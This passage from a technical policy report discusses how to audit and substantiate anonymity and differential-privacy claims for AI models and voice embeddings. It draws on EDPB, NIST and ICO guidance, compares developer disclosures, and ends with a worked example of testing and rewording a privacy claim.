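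Modi and colleagues illustrate how hard it is to interpret a low audit result. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the records with the largest gradients. The filter does not weaken the guarantee, because it scores each record using only that record and a model that already includes the noise. In six tests with a proven epsilon of 10, the filter lowered the audited epsilon from a range of 0.47–3.46 to a range of 0–0.69. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

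Canaries tend to have large gradients because auditors choose unusual records, so the filter removes the records the audit relies on. The researchers tried to design a canary that would stay in the training data, but the filter still removed it. They also checked other records, and none was as exposed as the canary had been without the filter. They conclude that either the filter improves privacy or current audits are too weak to measure what exposure remains.

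They did find one way to make the filter harmful, by inserting two groups of artificial gradients that pushed the model in opposite directions and canceled each other out. The filter removed one group, so the other group's effect was no longer canceled. The audited epsilon for the whole group rose from 4.4 to 27.3. This does not contradict the proven epsilon of 10, which covers a single record, and the attack required inserting gradients and knowing the filter's settings. But an auditor who had tried only ordinary canaries would have missed this increase.

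A high bound can also be wrong. At 95% confidence, up to one in 20 audits of correct programs could falsely report a violation, so an auditor who tests many programs should expect some false alarms. Repeating the audit with fresh runs can usually show whether a reported violation is real.

### Systems with no proven guarantee

An auditor can run the same test on a model trained without DP. In the example with 2,000 runs, the result would show that the training program's epsilon is at least about 3.2. This is evidence that a single record can noticeably change the model.

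But there is no proven upper limit on the leakage. If the audit's lower bound on epsilon is 0.5, a different canary or a stronger attack might raise it to 5 or 50. So a developer who reports an "empirical epsilon" of 0.5 has not shown that the model has any DP guarantee.

An auditor can test a table of unprotected embeddings by computing the canary's embedding and checking whether it is in the table. This attack would almost always be right, so the audit's lower bound on epsilon would keep rising with the number of trials. It is therefore clear, even without running the experiment, that no useful epsilon could describe the table's protection.

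Modi and colleagues nevertheless argue that audited epsilon is useful for comparing training methods, as long as people understand that it measures resistance to a particular set of attacks. They expect researchers to keep adding stronger attacks, so a model's audited epsilon may rise even if the model has not changed.

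## What evidence AI developers should provide

Official guidance in the EU, the United States and the UK lists the evidence a developer should have to support a claim of anonymity or differential privacy, but mostly does not specify how good the results must be.

### The EU's test for AI models

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether AI models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that they don't, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Authorities therefore have to judge each model separately.

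A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Some models fail this test by design, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate that person's voice.

The EDPB lists what authorities should look at when a developer says that its model is anonymous:

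| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Data sources | Steps to avoid or limit collecting personal data |
| Preparation | Filtering of irrelevant personal data, and reasons for any decision not to use anonymous or pseudonymous data |
| Training | Methods that reduce memorization, such as differential privacy |
| Outputs | Measures that make queries less likely to reveal training data |
| Engineering | Code reviews and audits that check whether the developer built what it planned |
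| Attacks | Tests of membership and attribute inference, data theft, repetition of training data, model inversion and reconstruction |
| Documentation | The threat model, who ran each test, when and how, the results, and the remaining risks |

A filter on a chatbot's answers is only partial evidence of anonymity. It can reduce what queries reveal, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the EDPB wants the assessment to cover people with direct access to the model. Authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use.

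The list sets no maximum for an attack's success rate or for epsilon, but the developer has to justify its claim of anonymity. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the protections worked, it can conclude that the developer has breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

Developers also have a strong incentive to claim anonymity. The EDPB says that if a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.

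The opinion is about models, so a developer who satisfies it has shown nothing about the feature table.

### NIST's guide to differential privacy claims

Near and Darais (2023) drafted *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) finalized it under the same title. NIST says the changes made the language more precise.

The draft arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each part depends on those below it. Epsilon is at the top, followed by the unit of privacy, then the algorithm and its correctness, and then the threat model, data security and data collection. A small epsilon therefore doesn't protect people if someone steals the raw recordings they appear in.

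Near and Darais report a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments show that values near the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully.

Two developers can also report different epsilons for the same protection. Many privacy calculations use another measure and convert it to epsilon and delta at the end. In an example from the draft, one guarantee converts to an epsilon of 1.45 with a delta of 10⁻², or to an epsilon of 4.39 with a delta of 10⁻²⁰. A developer who wanted a small epsilon could report the first pair, even though a delta of 10⁻² is far too large for most purposes. Near and Darais therefore recommend also publishing the original measure, so that others can convert it.

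They recommend protecting everything a user contributes, and warn about limits that reset. For example, if a telephone company limits how much each customer can contribute per month, the guarantee covers what a customer does in one month, but not a habit that continues from month to month, such as calling about the same medical equipment.

For audio, text and video, they say it can be difficult or even impossible to define a suitable unit of data to protect, because it is often unclear whose data a recording contains. A company could protect each minute of a recording, but that may not protect a person who speaks for an hour.

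### How the UK's guidance differs

In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says data is anonymous if the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote". To judge this, a company has to imagine a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder might be a journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner, and can search public records, question people who know the target and use AI chatbots. For valuable data, the company should also consider intruders with specialist skills or a willingness to break the law.

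A test that uses a reasonably competent intruder can be easier to pass than one that uses the best published attack. But the difference is shrinking now that AI agents can match people's online accounts when given instructions in plain language.

For large datasets, the ICO also allows a company that would struggle to assess everyone's risk to make an overall judgment, whereas the EDPB requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every person. The ICO considers contracts with recipients as well as technical controls.

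The ICO says a company that anonymizes data for its own use must not keep the originals or anything else that would let it identify people. If it does, the data is only pseudonymous.

This guidance has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025. In August 2026 the ICO also published draft guidance on research data for consultation. According to *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu, 2026), the draft says that both the words and the sound of the voice may matter in speech data. It also says that allowing researchers to analyze data only in a secure environment lowers the risk but doesn't automatically make the data anonymous.

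### What two developers have published

Otter, which sells software for recording and transcribing meetings, has made the kind of claim that customers often see. BuildBetter's *Do they own your data* quotes Otter's privacy policy of September 2024, and *Is Otter a Secure AI Note Taker?*, by its competitor Fellow, quotes Otter's security page as of May 2025. Google's technical report on VaultGemma, its language model trained with differential privacy, is much more detailed than Otter's claims.

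| Document | Claim | Object | Attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter's privacy policy | Otter trains on de-identified audio, and on transcripts that may contain personal information | Training data | None named in the quoted passage | None in the quoted passage |
| Otter's security page | De-identification prevents anyone from identifying an individual user | Training data | None named in the quoted passage | A "proprietary method" |
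| Google's VaultGemma report | Epsilon is at most 2 for each sequence, and tests detected no memorization | Trained model | Anyone, for the proof; someone with 50 tokens of a training text, for the test | A proof, the training settings and an extraction test |

"De-identified audio" could mean that Otter removes account names from the files, or that it also changes the speakers' voices. Removing names alone would leave every voice recognizable, while changing the voices might hide some speakers, depending on the method and the attacker. A customer can't tell from the quoted passages which Otter means. Otter may have good reasons for keeping the method private, and may have run tests it hasn't published, but without the results this is asserted anonymization.

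The claim on the security page is also about users, but a meeting can include people who have never signed up. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* describes a complaint by Justin Brewer, who joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 unaware that Otter would store and use the conversation. A developer who makes a promise about "users" should say whether it covers everyone recorded.

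Google published enough for others to check its reasoning, including the number of training rounds, the noise level and the accounting method. But *VaultGemma* reports no audited lower bound. Google took its clipping and noise code from JAX Privacy, and Cebere and colleagues found no violations in that library's DP-SGD code. However, Google wrote its own code for choosing the sequences in each batch, and a mistake there could weaken the guarantee even if the library is correct. Outsiders can attack the finished model because Google released the weights, but they can't run the usual canary audit, which requires inserting canaries before training.

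The extraction test could still miss rare cases. Google tried about a million samples and extracted none. If these had been a random sample of the training data, Google could be 95% confident that the same attack would work on fewer than three sequences per million. At that rate, up to 38,000 of the dataset's roughly 13 billion sequences (about 13 trillion tokens) could still be extractable. The proof makes this much less worrying than it would be for an ordinary model.

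Some organizations say they use differential privacy without publishing their settings. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, includes projects in its main list only if they have published their privacy parameters and privacy unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) cites a survey that found at least 42 deployments described in papers or blog posts. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) takes up a 2019 proposal to collect such details in a public database. This database would make the claims easier to compare, but someone would still have to test the software.

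### Should developers assess the risk or prove a limit?

Supporters of risk-based de-identification, such as the health data researcher Khaled El Emam, want companies to estimate the risk of identification in the circumstances and reduce it to an acceptable level. They argue that many published attacks assume access that real attackers won't have. They also want access controls to count as protection, and say that differential privacy reduces accuracy too much.

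Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the Netflix study, and the computer scientist Edward Felten object that nobody can estimate the risk from attacks that don't exist yet, or from data that someone will publish later. A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem because it holds whatever the attacker knows.

Some attacks do require access that an attacker is unlikely to have. For example, impersonating a speaker from similarity scores works only if the service reveals those scores. But the Netflix attack needed only a few facts about a person that a colleague might know.

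The risk of identification depends heavily on who can get the data. Suppose a company keeps callers' voice embeddings in an internal database that a dozen employees can use. It estimates a 2% chance each year that someone will misuse or steal the embeddings, and a 60% chance that this person could identify any given caller. Each caller's risk is then 1.2% a year, or about 11% over ten years. Deleting old embeddings or improving security would reduce this risk.

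These figures are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. An attack test can supply the 60%, but the 2% is largely a guess. The average also doesn't show that callers share the risk. In most years there is no theft, but a single one could expose 600,000 of a million customers.

Differential privacy offers little help with this store, because enough noise to protect each vector would make it useless. The practical protections are access controls, deletion and attack tests, so the risk-based side has the better argument. Even so, the embeddings are only pseudonymous, not anonymous, if the company keeps the recordings or a list matching vectors to accounts.

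If the company publishes the same table, anyone can attack it, the company can't take it back, and a risk assessment has to remain right for as long as copies exist. Assessments can become outdated quickly. In two years, the VoicePrivacy organizers' stronger attacker nearly halved the equal error rate for one anonymizer. A company that had published recordings relying on the 2024 test couldn't have withdrawn them in 2026.

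The case for a proof is much stronger here. Another advantage, Near and Darais point out, is that differential privacy losses add up predictably. If a company makes ten releases from the same data, each with an epsilon of 0.1, the total epsilon is at most 1. Ten separate assessments that each find a low risk don't combine into a reliable total, because an attacker can compare the releases.

Ramesh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model privately made it less accurate. Near and Darais say that current methods work best for simple models and very large datasets, so they may not suit a company with only 20,000 calls. The company may have to either accept a less useful model or train one without these methods and not release it publicly.

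A formal guarantee also requires judgment, because someone has to choose the epsilon and the unit of privacy. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls the choice between differential privacy, informal protections and testing a business or policy decision, and adds that sometimes none of them is enough.

A reasonable rule is to accept a well-tested risk assessment for data that stays under the company's control, but to require a proof of anonymity before anyone publishes person-level features as anonymous. Changing voice embeddings enough to meet that requirement would usually make them useless, so most companies shouldn't publish them. They could instead release statistics or a model with a differential privacy guarantee.

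### Matching the evidence to the claim

The broader a claim is, the more evidence it needs.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "We remove names" | The share of names the software missed in a sample that people checked |
| "Our partners can't identify anyone from the features" | Linkage, inversion and attribute tests in which the attacker has everything the partners have |
| "The features are anonymous" | The same tests for every likely holder, including the company's own staff |
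| "The model doesn't reveal its training data" | Membership, attribute and extraction tests on the finished model |
| "We train with differential privacy" | The proven limit, its unit, and an audit of the software |

For any claim beyond the removal of names, a developer should publish:

1. The object the claim covers, such as a feature table or a particular version of a model, and what related data the company still keeps.
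2. The unit of protection, such as a call, a customer, or everyone who speaks on a recording.
3. What the attacker holds, can query and already knows.
4. Results from the strongest known attack, adapted to the defense, with evidence that the attack works on unprotected data.
5. Separate results for the people who are most exposed.
6. The number of people tested, the false positive rate, and confidence intervals.
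7. For differential privacy, the proven epsilon and delta, the original privacy measure, the definition of neighboring datasets, and the audited lower bound.
8. Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and what access the testers had.
9. The date of the next test, and what would bring it forward.

The denoising attack on text embeddings showed the importance of adapting an attack to the defense. A developer should therefore give its testers the code for the defense and enough time to try to defeat it.

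Independent testers matter because a company's own measure can make its data look safe, as IQVIA's low risk score did. A company can show testers its code and data under a confidentiality agreement, as long as it lets them publish the results, including bad ones. To have a model tested, the company has to involve them before training starts.

The ICO gives sensible reasons to repeat an assessment early: a new attack, a newly published dataset that someone could match with the company's data, a new recipient, or a new purpose. A fixed date for the next assessment is still useful, because a company may not notice a new attack.

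Small developers could reasonably object to the cost, but the first three items require only a clear description, and a linkage test on a few thousand voice vectors can run on a laptop. Thousands of training runs would be excessive for a small internal model, where an audit with one run might be enough. A developer who can't afford a relevant test can still make a narrower claim.

### "We train only on non-identifying voice embeddings"

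Suppose the telephone company puts this sentence on its website. "Voice embeddings" could mean one speaker vector per call, or fifty vectors per second that also preserve much of what the caller said. "Only" might mean that the company deletes its recordings, or just that the training program doesn't read them. "Non-identifying" has no clear meaning until the company describes the kind of attacker it has in mind.

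The company explains that it computes one speaker vector of 256 numbers per call and stores it under a customer code. This is enough to reject the claim that the data is anonymous, because the company can match the code to an account. The company then deletes the codes, and deletes the recordings after 30 days. It now needs to test whether the remaining data is anonymous.

The company recruits 2,000 customers and collects two calls from each, made several weeks apart. An outside laboratory plays an attacker who has one call from a named customer and tries to find the vector of that customer's other call. The laboratory has the company's embedding model, trains its matching software on other people's calls, and sets the match threshold before it sees the test data.

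Suppose the attack correctly links 300 of the 2,000 customers, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 17%. It makes no false matches in about 4 million comparisons between different people. If the comparisons were independent, we could be 95% confident that the false match rate is below one in a million. But each voice appears in thousands of comparisons, so they are not independent and the uncertainty is greater.

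At a false match rate of one in a million, an attacker who had narrowed the search to 1,000 callers would get about 150 correct matches and one false match in 1,000 searches. The attacker could trust almost any match, so the embeddings identify people even though the attack misses 85% of them.

The laboratory also reports results for callers with unusual voices. If it links 20 of 40 callers with speech disorders, the interval is wide, about 34% to 66%, but even the lower end is twice the overall rate. It should also test customers with many calls separately, comparing an attacker's recording with each of that customer's vectors and keeping the closest match.

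Even a better result wouldn't justify the original sentence. If the attack had linked none of the 2,000 customers, the company could be 95% confident that it would link fewer than 0.15% of similar customers, which could still be nearly 1,500 people in a million. The laboratory would also need to check whether a classifier could infer illnesses from the vectors, and whether software could turn them into speech that passes a voice check.

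The model needs a separate test, for which the laboratory recruits volunteers before training. Each volunteer contributes several calls, and the laboratory uses the volunteers as canaries in a one-run audit. If the company trains with differential privacy, the laboratory can compare the audit's result with the proven limit on privacy loss for each customer.

With these results, the company could replace its sentence with something like this:

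> We compute one voice embedding per call and delete the recording after 30 days. In tests, an attacker with another recording of a caller found the right embedding for 15% of callers, and for half of those with speech disorders. We therefore treat the embeddings as personal data, restrict access to them and delete them after a year. We train our model on these embeddings with differential privacy, with an epsilon of 4 and a delta of 10⁻⁸ for each customer. An outside laboratory's attacks on the training software showed an epsilon of at least 1.3, with 95% confidence. The laboratory will publish its full results and repeat the tests by June 2027, or sooner if we change the embedding model or someone publishes a stronger attack.

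Customers would learn from this what the company keeps and for how long, and a regulator could check each figure. If a new attack linked 60% of callers the following year, the company would have to publish a new number and perhaps delete the embeddings sooner. But it would not have told anyone that their voice couldn't identify them.
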